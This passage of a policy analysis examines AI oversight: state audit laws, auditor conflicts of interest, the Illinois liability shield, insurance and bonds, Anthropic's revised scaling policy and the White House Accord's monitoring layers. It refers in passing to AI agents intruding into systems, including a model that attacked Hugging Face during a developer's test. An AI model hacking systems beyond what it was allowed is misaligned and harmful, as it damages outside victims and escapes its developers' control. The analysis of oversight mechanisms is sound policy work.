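OpenAI and Google both signed the EU's Code of Practice, which generally requires outside evaluation but allows exceptions that the Massachusetts amendment does not. They can therefore object to the Massachusetts terms without contradicting themselves, but they will find it harder to argue that outside evaluation is unworkable.

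Drecksler also reports that OpenAI wrote to the conference committee and Finegold on 18 and 19 August, and later said that it wanted independent assessments at the federal level. The FRONTIER Act would require such assessments at least every six months for the largest developers. If OpenAI campaigned for that provision, that would be good evidence that what it really objects to is differing state rules. If it asked Congress only for an Illinois-style audit, it would seem to object to the evaluation itself.

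Cost is unlikely to explain the opposition. METR used the equivalent of $400,000 in AI computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026). If each evaluation needed the same amount, three a year would cost $1.2 million, or about 0.24 per cent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. Specialists' pay would add to this, but the total would still be small for OpenAI or Google. They have more to lose from a published finding that a model is dangerous, or from a leak by someone who has seen an unreleased model.

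### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The act forbids payment that depends on the result, but the developer can hire a different auditor the following year. If an audit brings in $2 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep the client for another five years, a harsh report puts $10 million at risk. The ban on financial interests would stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but it doesn't clearly stop the auditor from selling the developer other services.

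Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who has worked on auditing laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

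An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this conflict of interest can distort audits. Gujarat required polluting factories to hire private auditors, whom the factories chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. The old system continued for 240 of them. For the other 233, the economists changed several things together:

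- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, when 59 per cent actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The cuts were largest at the plants that polluted most.

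The conflict of interest is much the same in AI, so legislators have good reason to separate auditors from the developers' money. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, which Anthropic has also endorsed. The Massachusetts amendment allows for such a fund, subject to the state's budget. Until the fund exists, developers would pay evaluators directly at market rates, and each evaluator would have to disclose to the attorney general its funding and its recent work for the developer.

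The amendment also lets the attorney general rate evaluators, partly on their record of finding serious problems. This would reward thoroughness, much as the bonus for accuracy did in Gujarat. But the ratings could also reflect feedback from developers, who might mark down the evaluators that caused them the most trouble.

Random assignment would be harder to copy. It works when many auditors can do the same job, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of those specialise in a single danger, such as cyberattacks. The state could still choose from a short list of qualified evaluators, so that no developer picked its own. Because Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, their results don't show how well central payment would work without random assignment or repeated measurements.

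Auditors' work is also harder to check in AI. A technician can remeasure a chimney's emissions and compare the reading with a legal limit, but there is no agreed unit for a model's ability to help a terrorist. A second team could at least repeat the first team's tests on the same model. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging companies to give several groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. For a compliance audit, a second auditor could re-examine a sample of the records.

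The Gujarat plants had another reason to respond to honest audits, since the state's pollution regulator could close them. No official in Illinois or Massachusetts could stop a developer from selling a model because of a bad report. Better auditors would therefore probably improve the information in audits more than the developers' conduct.

Other states are trying different arrangements. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two California laws, one setting standards for organisations that verify AI systems and the other creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should define an adequate audit and require evaluators embedded in the companies. New York started its own testing programme in November, with more than 80 scientists and publicly supported computing. Its researchers do not depend on developers for their pay, but Engadget's *New York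 will independently test AI models* notes that they can study only what the companies disclose publicly, which excludes unreleased models.

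## The Illinois liability shield, and what lawsuits and insurance can do

The Illinois legislature considered SB 3444 in the same session in which it passed its audit law. The bill would have shielded AI developers from liability for some of the worst disasters their models could cause. OpenAI backed it and Anthropic opposed it. An audit can show outsiders that a model is dangerous, but liability makes the developer pay if the model causes harm.

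### What SB 3444 would have done

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had met some publication conditions. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to result either from the model helping someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

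The shield would probably not have applied if a criminal had directed a model to carry out a billion-dollar attack on banks, because a human would have been in charge. It would have covered engineered pandemics and mass harm that models cause on their own, the dangers most frontier safety laws were written to prevent.

The publication conditions were light. The developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and then publish a summary of its test results. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the tests, danger thresholds and safeguards, and the developer could redact trade secrets. If the developer didn't expect a new model to differ materially from one it had already evaluated, it did not have to publish anything new. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency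 evaluate its models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already signed the EU's Code of Practice, so they would have had little more to do.

The exception for recklessness would have helped few victims. A reckless company knows about a serious risk and ignores it, while a negligent one fails to take reasonable care, perhaps without noticing the risk. SB 3444 would have protected the negligent company. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the injurer's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI is involved (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

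The threshold also meant that a developer could owe less when its model did more damage. If a negligent developer's model acted on its own and did $900 million of damage, the developer could owe the full amount, but it would owe nothing if the damage reached $1 billion.

### OpenAI's support and its reversal

*Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) reports that the bill was OpenAI's own initiative. *Wired* first reported the company's support, which *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) summarised in April. OpenAI told *Wired* the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. It told Munis it hoped state laws would inform a national framework.

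There is a reasonable argument for such an exchange. A developer may withhold a useful model if it could be ruined by liability for a disaster it could not reasonably have foreseen, and clear rules set in advance are easier to follow than a jury's later view of what was reasonable. But the exchange is fair only if developers must meet demanding rules to get the shield. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that developers would get "near total protection" in return for a very weak requirement.

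Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That description overstates the bill's reach, since victims could still have sued over smaller harms or over reckless conduct. But the shield would have covered Anthropic too, so the company opposed a bill that could have saved it money. It gave up little by doing so, because experts already thought the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which required safety plans and incident reports and, by Munis's account, made developers liable when a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

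In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had supported the bill for other reasons. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* describes the outrage that preceded her statement. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, for example, called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

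That is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which required publication only as a condition of the shield. Without the shield, the bill would have required almost nothing. OpenAI's April position fits a company that is worried about lawsuits and would accept new duties in return for legal protection. Its later support for the audit law, which contains no shield, is better evidence of a change of mind than its testimony.

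The bill never came to a committee vote. The Senate extended the committee's deadline three times and then, on 22 May, sent the bill back to the committee that assigns legislation, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

### What a victim has to prove

Without a shield, most claims for accidental harm in the United States are based on negligence. The victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under a well-known test from the American judge Learned Hand, a developer is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose an extra month of testing costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $2 billion accident from 2 to 1 per cent. The extra month would prevent $20 million of expected harm, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent under Hand's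 test.

In practice, Trout points out, courts tend to compare a company's conduct with what is usual in its industry. If no developer does the extra month of testing, a court may excuse them all. Developers then have little reason to look for better precautions, because finding one could raise the standard courts hold them to.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it was careful. Courts don't have to decide how much testing is enough, and the developer has a reason to find precautions that no rival uses. Paying for accidents that reasonable care wouldn't prevent also discourages it from releasing a model when the expected harm exceeds what it would earn from the model.

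If strict liability makes a developer pay for all of the harm a model causes, the developer may hold back a model that would do more good than harm, because it keeps only part of the benefits. Strict liability is therefore easiest to justify for severe harm to strangers, who have no contract with the developer and no way to avoid the risk. It is harder to justify for everyday mistakes that customers can check for themselves.

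Both rules require proof that the model caused the harm. Hugging Face could not identify the model that attacked it until OpenAI came forward, but identifying the model would not always be enough. Suppose 100 criminal groups attempt similar attacks. Ten would succeed without AI, but 15 succeed with help from a certain model. The model is responsible for five of the 15 successes, or a third. Civil courts usually require a victim to show that the model more likely than not caused the harm, so all 15 victims would lose and the developer would pay nothing. If 25 attacks succeeded, the model would be responsible for 60 per cent of them. All 25 victims could then win, although the model made the difference in only 15 cases.

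Courts could instead award each victim a share of the loss equal to the probability that the model caused it. California's Supreme Court did something similar in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). People who could not tell which company had made the drug that injured them were allowed to recover damages from the manufacturers according to market share. That approach could suit a crime committed with one of several equally capable models if someone could establish how often criminals use each, but open models leave few records of such use.

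### When the harm is larger than the company

Even a victim who can fully prove their case can collect only what the company has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Suppose a firm worth $50 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $2 billion would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm but reduce the firm's expected liability by only about $250 million, so the threat of lawsuits alone would not make it worth buying.

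| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $500 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected loss without the precaution (1%) | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Expected loss with the precaution (0.5%) | $2.5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Saving from the precaution | $2.5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Saving minus the $2 billion cost | +$0.5 billion | −$1.75 billion |

The firm declines the precaution even though society would gain from it. The firm would have to be worth $400 billion before the precaution paid for itself.

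A firm with limited assets does have one extra reason to spend on safety, because any money it saved would go to victims after a disaster. Trout cites work by the economist T. Randolph Beard on this effect, which is small when disasters are rare. In the example, it reduces the real cost of the $2 billion precaution by only about $10 million.

Trout asks whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on mid-2025 figures, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could. A sudden claim of that size could have bankrupted many of the start-ups, though OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money. Both have grown considerably since then. But much of a young AI company's value lies in its staff, its algorithms and investors' hopes, all of which could disappear in the disaster that causes the claims.

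Trout also doubts that limited assets are the main cause of carelessness in the industry. A company that loses its lead may not survive to face a lawsuit, and founders may be overconfident. Trout suggests that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would hardly behave differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. That is a guess about two people, and a large developer could absorb a $20 billion loss. But when the harm is $500 billion, even a cautious and patient firm has too little at stake.

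### Extra damages for near misses

Weil proposes that courts impose punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the victim's loss, when a small accident shows that a developer risked a catastrophe too large to compensate. The developer would then pay for the large risk while it still had the money.

In the example above, $450 billion of the harm would go unpaid, an expected shortfall of $4.5 billion. Suppose the same carelessness also had a 10 per cent chance of causing a minor accident with $100 million of damage. To recover the shortfall on average, a court would have to add $45 billion to the damages for the minor accident, nearly everything the firm owns. If the chance of a minor accident were 50 per cent, $9 billion would be enough. The method therefore works best for dangers that often cause minor accidents first, and it does nothing about a catastrophe that happens without warning.

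American law is also an obstacle. Most states reserve punitive damages for conduct worse than negligence. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will be constitutional, and an award of $45 billion would be 450 times. Judges may consider the harm the conduct could have caused, but they would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened.

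Large penalties for near misses would also give developers a reason to hide them. Anthropic told victims about intrusions that the victims had not noticed. A company that expected to pay billions after such a disclosure might search its records less thoroughly. The proposal would need a strict duty to report accidents and a much lower penalty for developers that report their own.

### What compulsory insurance can change

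A judgment-proof firm has little reason to insure itself against claims it could never pay, so insurance helps mainly if the law requires it. The insurer then sets a premium that reflects the whole insured risk, and can charge a careful firm less.

In the example, this price signal is weak. Suppose the law makes the $50 billion firm buy another $20 billion of cover, so that victims could collect $70 billion. The precaution would reduce the insurer's expected payout by $0.1 billion. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving, the firm's total gain from the precaution would be $0.35 billion, so it would still decline to spend $2 billion on it.

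But insurers can do more than set prices. They can inspect a company, make cover depend on certain safeguards, refuse to insure it, or pay for safety research. Trout's evidence suggests that they do this well only under particular conditions:

- The possible loss is large. Studies of pollution insurance find that it sometimes makes firms less careful about small, frequent leaks, but improves safety for disasters such as major oil spills.
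- One insurer covers a few large policies. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million receive far more attention.
- The insurer specialises. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on the results.
- The insurer keeps the benefit of its work. In a competitive market, a rival can offer a lower premium to a company that another insurer has just made safer.

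Insurance improves safety less when claims arrive decades after the mistake, as they did with asbestos, or when criminals adapt to each new defence. Insurers have also helped clients avoid liability through legal manoeuvres and superficial compliance instead of reducing harm. They do a poor job of pricing risks that nobody has imagined, and were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic.

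The effect of an insurance mandate depends heavily on its wording. Trout compares two versions, and the broad one would make many companies buy about $100 million of cover each while letting insurers exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would meet it through "captives", insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company, and little would change.

Trout prefers a narrow mandate that would require only the few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes from a highly rated, non-captive insurer. Insurers told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year, and that few would sell more than $500 million. At 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which a leading developer could afford if it were available.

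Legislators could make insurance available by encouraging developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. One member's accident would cost all the others money, so rivals would have a reason to watch one another's safety. But the members would also all benefit from low premiums and lenient inspections, which is why Trout wants the insurer to meet strict tests of financial strength. If developers refused to set up a mutual, the state could force existing insurers to offer cover jointly.

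### Insurers' retreat from AI risks

Without a mandate, insurers have been limiting their coverage of AI. Trout reports that they added more AI exclusions to their policies during 2025 as losses grew. That November, the industry press reported that Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, would introduce optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Insurers could start using them in January 2026.

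Until then, many ordinary policies had covered AI harm without mentioning it. A general liability policy might pay if an AI agent built into a product injured someone, and courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. These policies probably covered most small AI accidents, but almost all of them already excluded warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Since those exclusions already ruled out most catastrophes, the new ones mainly affect everyday accidents.

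When an insurer excludes AI losses from a policy, the loss falls on the company that bought the policy, or on the victim if that company cannot pay. The exclusion does not make an AI developer safer, but it may do some good if it leads customers to demand that developers cover their losses, or if insurers start selling separate AI policies with prices that reflect each model's record. People who have no contract with the developer would benefit only from the separate policies.

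### An industry pool with state backing

Nuclear power began with a similar gap, because no insurer would cover the first plants. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now requires the operator of a large reactor to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all such reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and these contributions provide about $16 billion. The operators are not liable for costs above that sum, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

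The pool gives each operator a reason to care about safety at every other plant. A similar arrangement for AI would make developers pay for some of the danger they create for one another, which is one cause of racing in Gan's model. It could also compensate victims who cannot prove which of several models harmed them.

A pool of money pledged by developers would not be large enough for the worst cases. If six developers each pledged $20 billion, the pool would hold $120 billion, less than a quarter of the loss in the $500 billion example. All six might also be in financial trouble at once, since an AI disaster could frighten investors away from the whole industry.

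The liability cap is the part least clearly worth copying. Like SB 3444, it leaves victims or taxpayers to bear the largest losses. But nuclear operators pay billions before the protection begins, and a federal regulator can refuse to license a plant or order it to close. Trout argues that a high cap reduces safety very little, because companies are unlikely to take much more care once the possible loss is enormous. That is plausible for a company that paying up to the cap would bankrupt, but less so for one that could pay several times the cap.

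The government could insure the losses above the cap and charge each developer according to its risk. This would work much like Pigou's tax, and officials would find the rate just as hard to set. A flat charge would be easier to administer, but Trout warns that compensation funds with flat charges, such as the American fund for oil spills, give companies no reason to be careful.

### A bond posted before release

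A bond avoids the problem of collecting money after a disaster, because the developer hands it over beforehand. Tan works out how large the bond would have to be in a race between two developers to deploy the first artificial general intelligence. The model uses five quantities:

- V is the value of the technology.
- I is the cost of deploying it.
- q (Tan's π) is the probability that it is safe.
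- D is what each developer loses in a catastrophe, whichever of them causes it.
- S is the share of the value that goes to the developer that comes second.

The expected payoffs are:

Deploying first: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

Coming second: SqV − (1 − q)D

A developer deploys once going first is worth at least as much as coming second. Both payoffs contain the same expected loss, (1 − q)D, so it disappears when one is set equal to the other. What remains is:

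V = I / [q(1 − 2S)]

Suppose the winner takes everything, so S is 0. Deployment costs $10 billion, the technology has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each developer $500 billion. A developer then deploys once the technology is worth $12.5 billion. Its expected payoff is then 0.8 × 12.5 − 0.2 × 500 − 10, or a loss of $100 billion. It deploys anyway because it expects to lose the same $100 billion if its rival goes first. If the catastrophe were ten times as costly, the threshold would still be $12.5 billion.

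A bond, B, changes the decision because only the developer that deploys can lose it. If the developer forfeits the bond when the system proves unsafe, the threshold with S at 0 becomes:

V = [I + (1 − q)B] / q

Someone who counted both developers' losses would wait until V reached [I + 2(1 − q)D] / q. The two thresholds are equal when B equals 2D, which is $1 trillion in the example.

In Tan's description, unlike in this equation, a developer forfeits the bond if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm follows. Since this makes the loss certain for any uncertified release, the threshold becomes (I + B) / q, and a bond of 2(1 − q)D, or $200 billion, would be enough.

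| Case | Value at which a developer deploys |
|---|---|
| Race without a bond | $12.5 billion |
| Race with a $50 billion bond, lost if the system proves unsafe | $25 billion |
| Race with a $50 billion bond, lost on any uncertified release | $75 billion |
| One developer with no rival, counting only its own losses | $137.5 billion |
| Decision that counts both developers' losses | $262.5 billion |

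The certificate-based bond is much stronger for the same money, and the authority can collect without waiting for a disaster. But it depends entirely on the certifier. If developers choose and pay that body, the bond has the same conflict of interest as Illinois's audits.

Even $200 billion is more than most companies could set aside. Tan accepts that a full bond is unrealistic for the worst catastrophes but argues that a smaller one would still slow deployment. Even a safe developer would lose $2.5 billion a year on a $50 billion bond that earned nothing, if it could earn 5 per cent on the money elsewhere. Smaller firms might have to leave the market. Outside investors could put up the money through a catastrophe bond, which pays them interest unless a specified event occurs, but they would demand a return that reflected the danger.

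A bond also does not remove the prize for winning. Tan's other remedy is to share that prize, but in this example sharing would delay deployment as long as the full bond would only if the loser received about 48 per cent. An American bond also would not apply to a Chinese developer, which matters because Tan has in mind the race between the two countries.

One of Tan's extensions concerns developers that trust their own systems more than their rivals'. If a developer believes that its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 79 per cent, its threshold falls from $12.5 billion to $6.25 billion. The worse the potential catastrophe, the sooner it deploys, because it sees more value in deploying before its rival. Both developers can believe their own system is safer, though at least one of them must be wrong.

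### Liability bills and lawsuits in late 2026

Bills in Congress would variously expand and limit AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models. In return, developers would have to publish technical details about each model. Both bills expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes them by then. The FRONTIER Act would not affect ordinary state lawsuits. Talks over a Senate draft that included a duty of care stalled in September.

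State legislators have proposed bills to increase developers' liability as well as bills to reduce it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), a bill from state senator Rachel Ventura, would let people sue a developer over a defective design or inadequate warnings. A business that substantially changes the product would be liable as if it were the developer. Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability. The Rhode Island bill, introduced in 2025, would apply strict liability when a model injures someone who was not using it.

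Industry groups object that AI does not fit product law. Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association said at the Illinois hearing that AI changes constantly and responds to what users type. She also said that liability for the ideas AI produces would violate the constitutional right to receive information. The constitutional argument has some force when a chatbot expresses an opinion, but very little when an agent deletes a company's records.

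The best-known injury cases concern chatbots and young people. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide. The judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so no appeals court will rule on the speech question in that case. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their 16-year-old son's death. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told the Illinois hearing that, by April 2026, at least seven families had sued AI companies after a child's suicide.

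These cases are easier to prove than most cases of AI harm because there are records of the conversations, which show which product was used. California's lawsuit over OpenAI's testing could be more informative about harm to strangers, but the state is seeking penalties and court orders, not compensation for Hugging Face.

The largest known payment by an AI developer to outsiders settled a copyright lawsuit. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, because it had downloaded the books from pirate libraries. No single author had lost enough to justify a long lawsuit against a wealthy company. A joint case was practical because the law sets a minimum payment for each work, a list showed which books Anthropic had taken, and one case could represent all the owners.

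### Which harms liability can reach

Liability works best when the victim can identify the model, show what it did and recover the whole loss from the developer. An intrusion during a developer's own test meets these conditions once the developer discloses it. Compensating the victims of the 2026 intrusions would require only small changes to the law. Strict liability for damage during testing, with lower payments for companies that report it, would make developers pay without a dispute over how careful they had been.

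Small losses to many people are harder to recover through lawsuits. If a model's error costs ten million people $20 each, the total is $200 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $20. Group lawsuits and fixed payments can solve this when records identify the victims, as they did for the authors. They do little for the costs of a general rise in cyberattacks or fraud, because no record connects one hospital's extra security spending to one model. A tax or an industry fund could cover such costs better than a lawsuit. The EU's withdrawn liability directive would have helped with only part of the problem of proof.

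Liability for losses of several billion dollars needs compulsory insurance or a bond behind it. Commercial insurance runs out above about $20 billion. An industry pool could raise the limit, perhaps to $100 billion or more, but a developer would still ignore part of any larger loss.

No payment can compensate the dead, and nobody could collect a payment after a catastrophe that destroyed courts and governments. A bond tied to a safety certificate could still deter a developer from releasing a model that might cause such a catastrophe, but only because the certifier judges the danger beforehand. The certifier then does much the same job as an authority that approves models before release, except that a developer willing to lose the money could release the model anyway.

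## Promises without penalties: Anthropic's changed policy and the White House Accord

A developer that withdraws a voluntary promise loses some trust but owes nobody money. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew one of the industry's best-known promises, a commitment to hold back models whose abilities had outpaced its safeguards. Seven months later, six companies made new promises at the White House.

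### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched them to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. If a model crossed a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to wait until they were. Williams and Freund describe this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a commitment to pause. The commitment mostly applied regardless of what rival developers did, but a footnote in the October 2024 version said that Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures.

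The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that nobody could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, even with the backing of a leading state. Anthropic itself plans to research better security, keep and analyse records of its critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. The company says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own.

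Anthropic replaced the old conditions with two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which the company says are not hard commitments. Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why the benefits justify it. In these reports, the company must disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

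Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The reviewer sees an almost complete text and may publish its disagreements. But the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They need approval from the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust only when their case relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose.

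Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead over every competitor. It also promises to delay them if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the catastrophic risk, while its own precautions fall short of theirs.

These promises do not cover the most dangerous kind of race. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are each a few months from a highly capable model, and two of the rivals have strong safeguards while the third has almost none. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and the third rival's carelessness in effect releases Anthropic from its commitment.

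### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do together. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Gan's model only partly supports the argument, because one developer's restraint still lowers the danger in the model. But all the developers in it are equally careful. A pause by the most careful company would help less, and could do harm if customers and researchers moved to a reckless rival.

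In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, stronger models were available.
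- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against safety rules.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. The research organisation RAND had found that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

These are good reasons to rewrite a standard that no company can meet, but weaker reasons to drop the duty to wait, because a company that cannot make a model safe can still hold it back. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. By September it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so an open-ended duty to stop could have cost its investors a great deal. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

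To its credit, Anthropic made the change openly. It considered and rejected keeping the old wording while defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply. Two months later, it also kept its Mythos model from general release, so it still exercised some restraint after dropping the promise.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would release models whenever it found its own arguments convincing. He credited the earlier policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, but added that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

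On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, made a broader attack on Anthropic, calling it "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February change as evidence. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories disagree about whether AI development should slow down or speed up.

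Anthropic's best defence against this charge is its February argument that a company leaving the race also loses its influence over how the race is run. A developer can sincerely fear a technology and still build it if it expects rivals to do so anyway. But every developer can say the same, and outsiders cannot tell which ones are reluctant unless a developer accepts some disadvantage that its rivals avoid, as Anthropic did when it promised to pause.

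### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also took rivals into account in their frameworks. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

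Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 requires no such event. It states that Google's adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google could therefore decline to apply a safeguard in the first place because too few others had adopted it. OpenAI's clause is narrower and has more conditions, so outsiders could more easily tell whether the company had misused it.

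Meta's framework of February 2025 used a definition with a similar effect. A model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a new model would not reach that level if a rival had already released one that could do the same damage.

All these clauses make some sense. If criminals can already download a dangerous model, strict limits on a second one inconvenience honest customers and protect few people. But a safeguard measured against a rival's has no fixed minimum. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 60 per cent. If OpenAI judged that the overall risk had barely changed, it could weaken its own filters to 70 per cent and still be the more careful company. A third developer could then compare itself with both. Each step might add little danger, but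 together the steps could increase the danger greatly without any company having chosen that result.

### What six companies signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026, after the summer's agent intrusions, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

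The one-page text describes four layers of control but gives no dates. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What the company should do | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and stop them from breaking into other systems | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
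| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Unlike many earlier promises, the Accord applies its controls during training, so they could cover a test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. They also address hacking by the models themselves.

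The Accord's omissions are more important than its contents. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the Accord sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, names no auditors and does not say what they must test. Companies do not have to publish the audits. The Accord also does not limit how fast they develop new models, so in Gan's model the race continues as before.

The audit resembles the compliance check in Illinois more than the evaluation proposed in Massachusetts, because the auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended, and so could report favorably on weak controls. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, and under the December timetable it can hire the auditor a month before those standards are in place.

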